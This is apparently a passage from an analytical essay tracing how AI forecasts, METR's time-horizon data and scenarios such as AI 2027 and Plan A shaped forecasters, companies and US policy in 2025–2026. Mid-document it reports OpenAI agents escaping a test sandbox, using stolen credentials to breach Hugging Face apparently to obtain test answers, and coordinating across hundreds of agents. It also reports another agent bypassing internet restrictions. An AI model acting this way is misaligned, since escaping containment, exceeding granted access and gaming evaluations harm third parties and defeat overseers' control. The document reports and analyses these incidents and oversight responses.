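Marcus also makes the much larger claim that many of the scenario's talking points have appeared among Washington's, and that the country has built its national policy around the idea that AGI is imminent. He doesn't cite an order, budget or speech that draws on the scenario. Similar talking points are weak evidence of its influence, because officials were hearing the same forecast from companies. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Anthropic told the White House's science office in March 2025, a month before the scenario came out, to expect "powerful AI" in late 2026 or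 early 2027. Anthropic used the term to mean systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines.

Marcus's own argument is another reason to doubt that *AI 2027* convinced officials that AGI was near. He calls such texts practically marketing materials for OpenAI and Anthropic, which he says want people to believe this so that they can raise money. If the companies were already spreading that belief, the scenario may only have made it more vivid.

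No official action is known to have resulted from AI 2027. Congressional staffers played the tabletop exercise, and Kokotajlo later testified to the Senate, but these are forms of attention rather than action.

### Did forecasters move towards 2027?

If the scenario had persuaded forecasters, their expected dates should have been earlier than they would otherwise have been. The forecasting site Metaculus has a long-running question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Metaculus), which sets a lower bar than AGI. The table lists the question's medians beside the authors' medians for AGI.

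| Date of forecast | Metaculus, weakly general AI | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | December 2026 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025, when the scenario came out | – | 2028 | 2031 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | November 2027 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | – | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | – | – |

The last Metaculus value before AI 2027 was published dates from 21 December 2024, over three months earlier. From then on, the median moved steadily later. The forecast for a harder Metaculus question, which also requires robotic abilities, moved from 2031 in December 2024 to October 2032 in July 2026. At first sight, AI 2027 did not persuade forecasters to expect earlier dates.

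But a median also moves later as time passes without the event happening. In December 2024, forecasters gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 10 September 2025, a 50% chance by 11 December 2026 and a 75% chance by 5 October 2029. Suppose someone held exactly this forecast and learned nothing by September 2025 except that no such system had arrived. Their new median would be the date by which the old forecast reached 62.5%, which is the 25% that had passed plus half of the remaining 75%. A smooth curve through the three dates puts this at about the end of 2027.

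The actual median on the question Anthony (2020) opened was 17 October 2027 as of 30 October 2025. So the news of those ten months may have made forecasters expect the system slightly sooner than they otherwise would have, although their median date moved later by ten months. The difference is too small to rely on, because a crowd doesn't update like one careful person and some forecasters leave old forecasts unchanged.

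Even a clear jump in April 2025 wouldn't have shown that *AI 2027* caused it. METR published its time-horizon measure in March, and Anthropic sent the White House its forecast the same month. Wiblin (2026) says that short timelines had spread through the AI world in early 2025 because of o1 and o3, OpenAI's first reasoning models. Those models explain the shift at least as well as the scenario does. Sentiment swung back toward longer timelines in the second half of the year, which the scenario can't explain, because it was still as famous as ever.

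The comparison has other weaknesses. Hundreds of people had seen drafts or played the exercise before publication, so the scenario may already have influenced the "before" forecasts. The group of forecasters also grew from 1,554 people in December 2024 to about 1,700 in October 2025, and the scenario may have attracted some of the newcomers. An experiment could avoid these problems by giving the scenario to a random half of a group of forecasters and comparing the two halves' answers a month later.

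The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel can't supply the missing comparison, because the survey behind its latest figures took place a year after the scenario. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median arrival date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median panellist considered 80% likely. The institute also used a demanding definition of AGI, an AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus uses a different definition, so its figures aren't comparable, but the panel's figures do show that after a year of publicity for the scenario, the typical expert still expected AGI much later than 2027.

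Kokotajlo's and Lifland's own revisions are more informative because both recorded their reasons. Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because Lifland and a colleague had convinced him that the gap between doing well on benchmarks and doing real research would take time to close. Lifland moved his back to 2033 in July 2025 after correcting errors in the group's model and because of evidence that AI tools can slow programmers down. He credits two outside critics, Peter Johnson and a blogger called titotal, with pointing out problems in the model. This is good evidence that independent criticism changed a published forecast, although the forecasters were independent writers themselves.

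The revisions can also go the other way. In April 2026 the group published *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026), subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Lifland had told Filan that the group's timelines might by then be a bit shorter than its last official figures, and mentioned Anthropic's new model Opus 4.6 and the growing revenue from its coding tool.

### METR's time horizon

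METR's measure is also independent work, but it consists of data. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long skilled people need for each one. It then gives the tasks to an AI model and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where h is the model's time horizon and b says how quickly its success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. If b were 1, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon. A horizon of 14 hours therefore doesn't mean that a model can reliably do two days' work. It means that the model fails about half the time on tasks that would take a person 14 hours.

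In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gives a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). Horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. In March, METR corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so it sets a trend of four months per doubling back by less than six weeks.

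The choice of trend matters much more. Going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about seven doublings. That would take roughly 20 months at 89 days per doubling, or nearly four years at 196 days.

Lifland expects still faster growth, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. He thinks AI will eventually beat the best people at tasks of any length, which would make its horizon infinite, and a horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite. If the first doubling takes d days and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after d/(1 − r) days. If d is 89, that takes about two and a half years when r is 0.9, but about 24 years when r is 0.99.

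Past data can hardly distinguish these cases. In the model released with the scenario, Lifland gave steady doubling and accelerating doubling 45% each and a slowdown the remaining 10%. He later put 90% on acceleration. He told Filan that this belief isn't very sensitive to the past data, and that he set the rate partly from his own sense of how much harder a 500-year task is than a 100-year one. He also measures progress against computing power and better algorithms instead of calendar time, because he expects investment in both to grow more slowly in the 2030s if AGI hasn't arrived. People also disagree wildly about how long a horizon an AI would need to fully automate coding.

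The measure has problems. Filan, who worked at METR when he recorded the interview, pointed out that the human times come from people who succeeded. If only one person in 10,000 could do a task in an hour and an AI managed it 30% of the time, the AI would look worse than a person who takes an hour, although it did far better than most people would. Some of the human times are only estimates.

By spring 2026, METR also had too few tasks that the best models failed, so it couldn't locate the task length at which they fail half the time. In May 2026 it put that length at "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. For the strongest models, the measure now gives only a lower limit, so it can't show whether progress is still speeding up.

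### Who changed an estimate because of it

The AI Futures Project is the clearest case. Lifland calls METR's measure the most useful thing his group found for predicting when AGI might arrive, and one of the two versions of the group's original forecasting model extrapolated METR's trend. In the interview, he said his median forecast had been around 2031 after that work, down from the mid-2030s a year earlier.

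METR's work clearly mattered to him, but judging by his written record, its time-horizon graph may have mattered less than he remembered. Most of the shift, from 2035 to 2032, had happened by December 2024, before METR published the measure. He attributed that part to early versions of the group's model and to surprisingly high scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR had also made. Only the last year of the shift, from 2032 to 2031, came after the time-horizon data.

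Companies and governments cite the measure too. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that horizons are doubling roughly every four months and that, if this continues, AI systems could in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks. The British government's AI Security Institute calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's stricter 80% horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

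Both organisations cited METR's numbers in a forecast or an estimate of their own, which is evidence of use that *AI 2027* lacks. But neither says that the numbers changed its view of when AGI will arrive. Anthropic's submission to the White House attributed its early date to an earlier essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, so the date can't have come from METR's graph, which supported a view Anthropic already held.

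Data doesn't change everyone's mind either. In another 2026 report, the Forecasting Research Institute said recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, even though these experts had access to the same results as everyone else.

The influence of data is easier to trace than that of narrative, partly because forecasters look rigorous when they cite a graph but gullible when they admit that a frightening story or persuasive colleagues swayed them. Lifland made a rare admission of this kind. His median fell by three years in mid-2024, from 2038 to 2035, and he thinks this was at least partly because he was spending so much time around people with shorter timelines. That shift was as large as the one he later attributed to the model and RE-Bench, and there would be no evidence of it if he hadn't written it down.

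## AI 2040, the Hugging Face attack and the calls to slow down

*AI 2040*, a scenario from the same group as *AI 2027*, was published on 9 July 2026 and described how the world could slow AI down. Two days later, OpenAI's AI agents began breaking into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. By the end of the year, developers had paused some of their training, more than 1,200 of their employees had asked for ways to slow the whole industry, and Anthropic's chief executive had written that progress must slow. *AI 2040* may have contributed to this, but the attack might explain all of it, and one company had called for the option of a slowdown before either event.

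| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for an option to slow or pause frontier AI |
| 9 July | The AI Futures Project publishes its plan for a slowdown, Plan A |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its own models were responsible |
| 23 July | Two members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act |
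| 28 July | Employees of frontier developers publish an open letter on pacing |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei publishes his case for pacing |
| 29 September | President Trump and six technology companies sign a White House accord |
| 30 September | Daniel Kokotajlo testifies to a Senate subcommittee |
| 30 November | Amodei proposes a law and says Anthropic has delayed its next model |

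Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Anthropic disclosed at the same time that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that the company wanted people to be able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development so that safety research and society could catch up. Plan A came out five weeks later, so its publication can't have prompted the call. Ideas may still have passed privately between Anthropic and the Plan A team, in either direction, because the team had consulted experts at the big companies while writing.

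### What Plan A asks for

*AI 2027* was a forecast, but *AI 2040* introduces its scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). The scenario's name, "Plan A", probably comes from Ryan Greenblatt, one of the post's six authors. Nine months earlier, he had used the term for strong international cooperation that allows about ten years for safety work.

In the AI Futures Project's story *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. Their intervention delays superintelligence, which companies would otherwise have built in 2030, until 2040. All AI research also becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

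The deal has to work between two countries that expect each other to cheat. Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the text, explains the mechanism in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*:

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and only a few factories make.
2. They trace the existing chips through sales records and by looking for data centres that use a whole power plant's output. The authors estimate that this would find 98.5% of them.
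3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can see what the other is doing. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to get ready.
4. They set a ceiling on what AI may be able to do and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they stop at roughly the level of the best human minds. They keep these AIs locked in secure data centres and use them to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

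AI 2040 argues against going much slower than this because the deal might fall apart first. Alexander points out that the START nuclear treaties held for a few decades, but the Iran nuclear agreement barely lasted two years. A country could also use the missing 1.5% of chips for a secret project, which AI 2040 calculates would need somewhat more than a decade to become decisive. As chips and algorithms improve, a dangerous AI might eventually need only the equipment of a university laboratory, which no inspector could track.

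Semafor found the plan less hostile to AI than its critics had assumed, since it promises enormous economic growth, but thought it read a bit like a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed. A commenter under the announcement objected that the scenario seems to assume American politicians will have accepted the AI safety community's worldview by 2028, including the idea that AI policy and China policy are inseparable. The commenter thought a government frightened enough to make such a deal would more likely take over the companies instead, which is close to what Aschenbrenner predicted in "Situational Awareness".

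Plan A says the companies' leaders understand the danger and carry on because each sees himself as a lesser evil than his rivals. It refuses to recommend a lesser evil and instead advocates something it considers good. "If enough people do likewise, it can happen," it says. This reverses the self-fulfilling objection, because Plan A is meant to make careful development more likely by describing it.

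### Ideas ready for a crisis

Alexander also sees the plan as preparation for a crisis, citing the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only then, and that the future belongs to whoever has a plausible plan ready. He says the group released Plan A in this spirit, though he adds that his post is only his own opinion. Kokotajlo stated more modest hopes. He told Semafor that the aim was careful analysis more than persuasion, and that he hoped "more savvy people" would turn it into something compelling. In Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), he defends recommending what would be good even if the audience probably won't listen.

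The political scientist John Kingdon gave a more detailed account of how prepared proposals become policy in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after interviewing people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. Problems reach officials through crises, statistics and complaints. Specialists keep proposals in circulation for years, often when nobody in power wants them. Politics changes with elections and the public mood. Kingdon thought these three streams of problems, proposals and politics ran mostly separately. When a crisis or a political change creates demand for action, a policy window opens briefly, and people who already have a proposal present it as the solution. Proposals tend to succeed when officials think they can carry them out, pay for them and defend them to voters.

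If Kingdon is right, a crisis largely determines when a government acts, and the proposals already available largely determine what it does. The timing of what followed the attack would then be poor evidence of Plan A's influence, and the content would be better evidence. An action that owed something to Plan A should include one of its unusual features, such as jointly audited data centres or a shared ceiling on AI's abilities.

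### The attack, and a bill written before it was public

OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off while testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The models were the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research system, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). They escaped a closed test environment through a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems, apparently to steal the test answers. METR investigated the following month and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mostly trying to understand how the scoring worked.

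The damage was small. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but saw no sign that they had altered any public models. Hugging Face contained the intrusion on its own and reported it to the police days before OpenAI connected the attack to OpenAI's tests.

On 23 July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. It would require the largest developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, to report serious incidents and to preserve records of them. The secretary of homeland security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

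*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) gives two reasons for the bill: the Hugging Face attack and the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which had led the Commerce Department to use an export law to shut them down. The announcement doesn't mention Plan A or any other scenario.

But the bill was not a response to the attack either. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the posted draft is dated 13 July. That was three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and eight days before OpenAI admitted its part in it. The attack gave the sponsors a much better argument for a proposal they already had. By 6 August Lieu was telling CNBC that further hacks by rogue agents made it urgent to pass the bill that year, according to the Office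 of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch bill* (2026).

The bill also fits the attack imperfectly, as one would expect if it was written for another purpose. A developer can't use a kill switch against an attack it hasn't noticed, and Hugging Face noticed this one first. The bill's requirement to keep forensic records would have been more useful.

Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) records that on 21 July, the day of OpenAI's announcement, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing frontier models and reporting incidents. Such a bill takes more than an afternoon to draft, so work on it almost certainly began before the announcement.

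All this supports Kingdon's theory, though the policy window was probably open before the attack. Anthropic had revealed in April that its unreleased Mythos model could find security flaws that had gone undetected for nearly two decades, and the administration had begun to act as a gatekeeper for new models. By July it had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

Four independent groups endorsed the bill: the AI Policy Network, ControlAI, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI. A Future of Life Institute staff member also praised it. Their support doesn't show whether any of them suggested the idea or helped draft the bill. If one did, that would be influence through lobbying, and a published plan might have had little to do with it.

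### A letter from inside the companies

Five days after the bill, employees of the frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories warn that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control. They say industry and governments may therefore need "the option to buy time", but competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

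The letter is much narrower than Plan A. The signatories want the tools to exist in case somebody needs them, while Plan A calls for governments to use such tools to hold back superintelligence for about a decade. The letter doesn't set a date or a limit on AI's abilities, include a role for chips, or ask for public research or a deal with China. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed, wrote in a comment reprinted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* that most signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a pace still much faster than today's.

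The letter's narrow wording attracted support that Plan A could not have had. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi argues that the word "pacing" helped because people could sign without accepting a pause or agreeing about the risk of extinction. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A count on the day of publication found 546 signatories from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, or about 10%, 3% and 2% of the people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn. The letter therefore had far more support among prominent researchers than among staff in general.

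The statement cites neither Plan A nor the attack. Its main concern is automated AI research, which Anthropic had also raised in June, and Anthropic cited its June research when it endorsed the statement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording. Altman was in a position to know, and his account suggests that the text reflects what companies were willing to sign.

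The attack probably helped to collect signatures. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, told Nolan he guessed that many people felt a general unease with many causes, and that the risks of misaligned and self-improving AI go together. But only a week passed between OpenAI's admission and the publication, which is very little time to agree on a text with rival companies and gather over a thousand names, so the organisers may well have started earlier.

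Independent writers also played a distant part in this. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in his comment on the letter that the world was racing towards an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician I. J. Good described that idea in 1965, and forum writers discussed it for decades when few companies took it seriously. Kingdon thought most proposals became respectable this way, as people slowly got used to them. If that happened here, the influence was real, but it can't be credited to one text or tested on a few months of events.

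### The organisers and the charge of coordination

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave the letter organisational support, which led to the accusation that outsiders had engineered the whole campaign. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation for the student newspaper the *Stanford Review*, Wang (2026) alleges "a premeditated effort" by effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour) to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. According to Wang, they exploited the letter, the attack and the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to gain influence.

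Wang's evidence consists of jobs, donations and funders. Guidelight's leaders are Page Hedley and Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who criticised Astra's design. Hedley has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016, and was later a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. He also advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from the philanthropic organisation of Dustin Moskovitz, a prominent effective altruist. Adler donated to a political committee that Anthropic funds through an intermediary. Wang also notes that Anthropic is the second-largest contributor to Lieu's campaign and the largest to that of Jay Obernolte, a Republican who introduced a revised AI bill on the same day as Lieu.

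These ties show that the organisers had connections to the movement and to the companies, but not that anyone planned the campaign in advance. To show that, Wang would need evidence such as messages, early drafts or grants that predate the attack and describe what the group meant to do. People who have worked on AI safety for ten years usually share funders and former employers, whether or not they are carrying out a plan. The contributor rankings are even weaker evidence, because American companies can't give directly to congressional candidates, and such totals usually combine donations from employees and political committees. The bill that Lieu sponsored would also let the government shut down Anthropic's models.

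Wang makes two mistakes that happen to strengthen the story. Wang calls Lieu the first member of Congress to draft legislation in direct response to the attack, but the draft is older than the disclosure. Wang also writes that the letter's signatories called on the government to slow AI development, when they asked only for the tools to do so.

Some coordination certainly took place, since collecting signatures from rival companies requires it, and the organisers disclosed their role. They may have been important, because an OpenAI employee can't easily canvass Anthropic's staff, and both groups might trust an outside organisation to hold the list. If the letter would have failed without Guidelight and Encode, then outsiders clearly changed what people at the companies did, though by organising them rather than by writing a plan. The available evidence doesn't show whether it would have failed.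 As an opponent of the campaign, Wang also has a reason to exaggerate how much a small network achieved, and so do the network's own fundraisers.

### The pauses

The companies' pauses have the clearest cause of that summer's events. Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and said it forced OpenAI to pause its training. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning meant for deployed models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August.

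Anthropic reviewed its own tests and disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it reported that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training environments for several weeks.

In late September OpenAI announced a wider pause on training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent that got around a restriction on internet access on 20 September (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI then shelved the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

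In each case a company stopped work after its own systems did something alarming, and restarted or planned to restart once it had better safeguards. The incidents are enough to explain the pauses without Plan A or the letter. The scaling policies may have contributed, because some outside experts thought the attack had crossed the "critical" threshold at which OpenAI had promised to stop. If the policies did contribute, METR's 2023 proposal influenced the pauses more than the plan published two days before the attack.

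### Amodei's case for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for more than a pause after an incident. He writes that companies must improve AI's abilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up, and he proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators continuing access, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, with help from their governments. Third, the democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states.

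He says he changed his mind because AI had been drastically speeding up AI research since about that summer, and because the attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei also discusses the 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an independent group, which called for a pause. He thinks a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Now he thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By his account, the outsiders' idea had been available for three years, and he took it up when the facts changed. That would be reflection, or at most a policy window inside one company. But Amodei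 has a motive to tell it this way, since he would otherwise have to admit that the people he disagreed with in 2023 were right.

The essay does show some influence from independent work. Amodei takes his central phrase from the employees' letter and links to it, but the phrase is hardly an outside contribution, because he had signed the letter and his company's rival had helped write it. His description of the swarm relies on METR's investigation. Without that investigation he might have been almost as worried, but he would have had to rely on OpenAI's account of its own failure.

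Plan A, by contrast, doesn't seem to have shaped Amodei's proposals. It calls for the United States and China to slow down together on roughly equal terms, and counts it as an advantage that China would welcome a tie. The Indian Express reports that Amodei wants to keep advanced chips away from China and widen the American lead over three to five years, partly to create room for negotiation later. He would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and he considers a full global pause unlikely because it would be so hard to verify. Plan A, which devotes much of its attention to verification, reaches the opposite conclusion.

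Another explanation is that a slowdown would suit Anthropic. It was already preparing to sell shares to the public when it called for the option of a pause in June (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that by September Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. Common limits might protect its lead, and investors might like to hear that its technology is powerful enough to need them. This could explain why Anthropic asked for rules that bind everyone, but it explains less well why Altman, whose company was behind, agreed with Amodei.

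Agreeing with the calls also required little sacrifice until somebody slowed down. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* observed that Anthropic and its competitors kept announcing more powerful models during the autumn. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, announced some voluntary measures and outlined a law. Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January. It would also wait 14 days after training a model before using the results to improve later ones. Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days for the law, so Anthropic's own wait is only about a sixth to a quarter as long.

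According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei says no incident prompted the delay of at least six weeks. That makes it better evidence than the summer's pauses that an argument can slow a company down. But the argument seems to have been his own, and he calls the measures experiments, not permanent commitments. Parts of the proposed law also predate the attack, since in June Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already asked for regular risk reports and independent evaluation.

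### What Washington took up

The White House accord of 29 September was the main action by the executive branch. It is voluntary, and none of its internal controls, audits or board reviews limits how fast a company may develop AI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026) that Trump made that vow on the same day and had said a few days earlier that the country wasn't going to put on the brakes. Meta's chief scientist had signed the employees' letter, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. He said Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026).

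The next day, Kokotajlo spoke for five minutes to a subcommittee chaired by Senator Josh Hawley. He didn't mention Plan A by name in the talk, which is reprinted in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026). He referred to the attack throughout and warned that companies with automated research would have swarms hundreds of times larger. He put the chance of such automation by the end of 2028 at about 50%.

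His two requests were also easier to grant than an agreement with China. He wanted the companies to be much more open about their work, and complained that METR had been allowed to investigate only one incident and had spent only six days on OpenAI's premises. He also wanted less computing power to go to AI research. If OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of theirs for it, as he says recent estimates suggest, cutting that share to 10% would leave more for customers and safety work. He thought talk of pacing had so far changed nothing important. His test of a real slowdown was whether the trend lines of the companies' progress towards automated research bend downwards.

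The witness who wrote the most ambitious proposal behaved as Kingdon would predict. He used his five minutes in an open policy window to tie two modest requests to the attack, which everyone in the room had heard about. Both requests are in the spirit of Plan A, which also relies on open research and slower automation. But if Congress adopts either one, it will be hard to tell whether the scenario, the testimony or the attack was the reason.

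In Congress, supporters of a slowdown disagreed on how far to go. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that some AI safety experts thought Amodei's law wouldn't stop the most dangerous advances. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. That is stricter than Plan A, which aims to build it eventually. Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable.

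Democrats won a majority in the November elections, which may improve the chances of a federal law, but Trump can veto one, and Congress can override him only with two-thirds of both chambers. Any bill that hasn't passed by the time the new Congress meets in January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. The summer's events may therefore lead to no statute, even though several drafts were ready.

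The closest step to Plan A's central idea was an agreement between the White House and China after a summit in September. They agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks, which Amodei welcomed. Hotlines date from the Cold War, and nothing about this one suggests that the scenario inspired it. Plan A's deal comes in 2029, so it would be unfair to call the plan a failure because nobody had adopted it by the end of 2026. If American and Chinese negotiators ever discuss limits on AI, a proposal for a joint register of chips and data centres that each side's inspectors can enter would suggest Plan A's influence.

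## Outside evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic could act alone on only the first of the three steps in Amodei's essay on pacing. It promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and records. Less than five weeks later, it announced that a team from METR had company computers and office space. METR had wanted better access for years, so this is a good case to examine for outside influence.

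### What outsiders could see before

In its 2023 proposal for scaling policies, METR asked each company to explain how outsiders could check that it kept its promises. At the time, outsiders could check very little. METR was still part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) when it tested GPT-4, and ARC warned that it couldn't reliably judge the model's dangerous abilities without access to the final version and a chance to train it further. METR later published a post to correct the impression that it officially oversaw the big companies and would raise the alarm if something went wrong.

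In one forum discussion, an Anthropic employee doubted that any outside body could yet carry out a proper audit. In another, a METR employee argued that the companies' reluctance to share information was a bigger obstacle than METR's capacity. They listed kinds of oversight that would take METR little work, such as embedding one of its people in a company to watch its processes. The embedding idea is an early version of the proposal, though only a passing remark in a comment.

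In 2024 Anthropic had also given Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research employee-level access to its models for research. He recommended the arrangement to other companies in a message that Anthropic's communications team read before he posted it.

METR's access then grew in steps, according to its dated list of publications. In October 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that a model might sabotage the company's work, with more access than it had in any earlier evaluation. In March 2026 it published the results of an exercise in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents. METR (2026) wrote that such exercises helped develop "best practices for embedding third party evaluators inside frontier AI companies". Amodei published his essay six months later.

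By then METR staff were already working at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times. Kokotajlo had complained to the Senate that METR got only six days on OpenAI's premises.

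### The promise and the terms

Amodei asked every frontier developer to give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of evaluators "such as METR" (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). The team would check that the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in expanding outsiders' access (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

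In mid-October, however, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators published, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day, and CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms and the dispute that preceded them.

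Six METR employees get roughly the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The METR employees can't access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

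METR can publish what it finds about risks, incidents and the company's practices. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then say in public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the missing information. Other evaluators get less:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First, used by the biosecurity group SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve |
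| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third, used by METR | Employee-like | Similar to the second tier |

The looping that alarmed critics of OpenAI's Astra is an architectural choice. Because of the ban on architecture, an evaluator might not learn about a similar change at Anthropic, or might be unable to report it.

It is also unclear who can end the arrangement. Gyges argued in September that METR had no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't revoke, and the terms announced since then barely address this. Anthropic promised in the White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but it could choose someone other than METR.

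### Did METR's proposals cause this?

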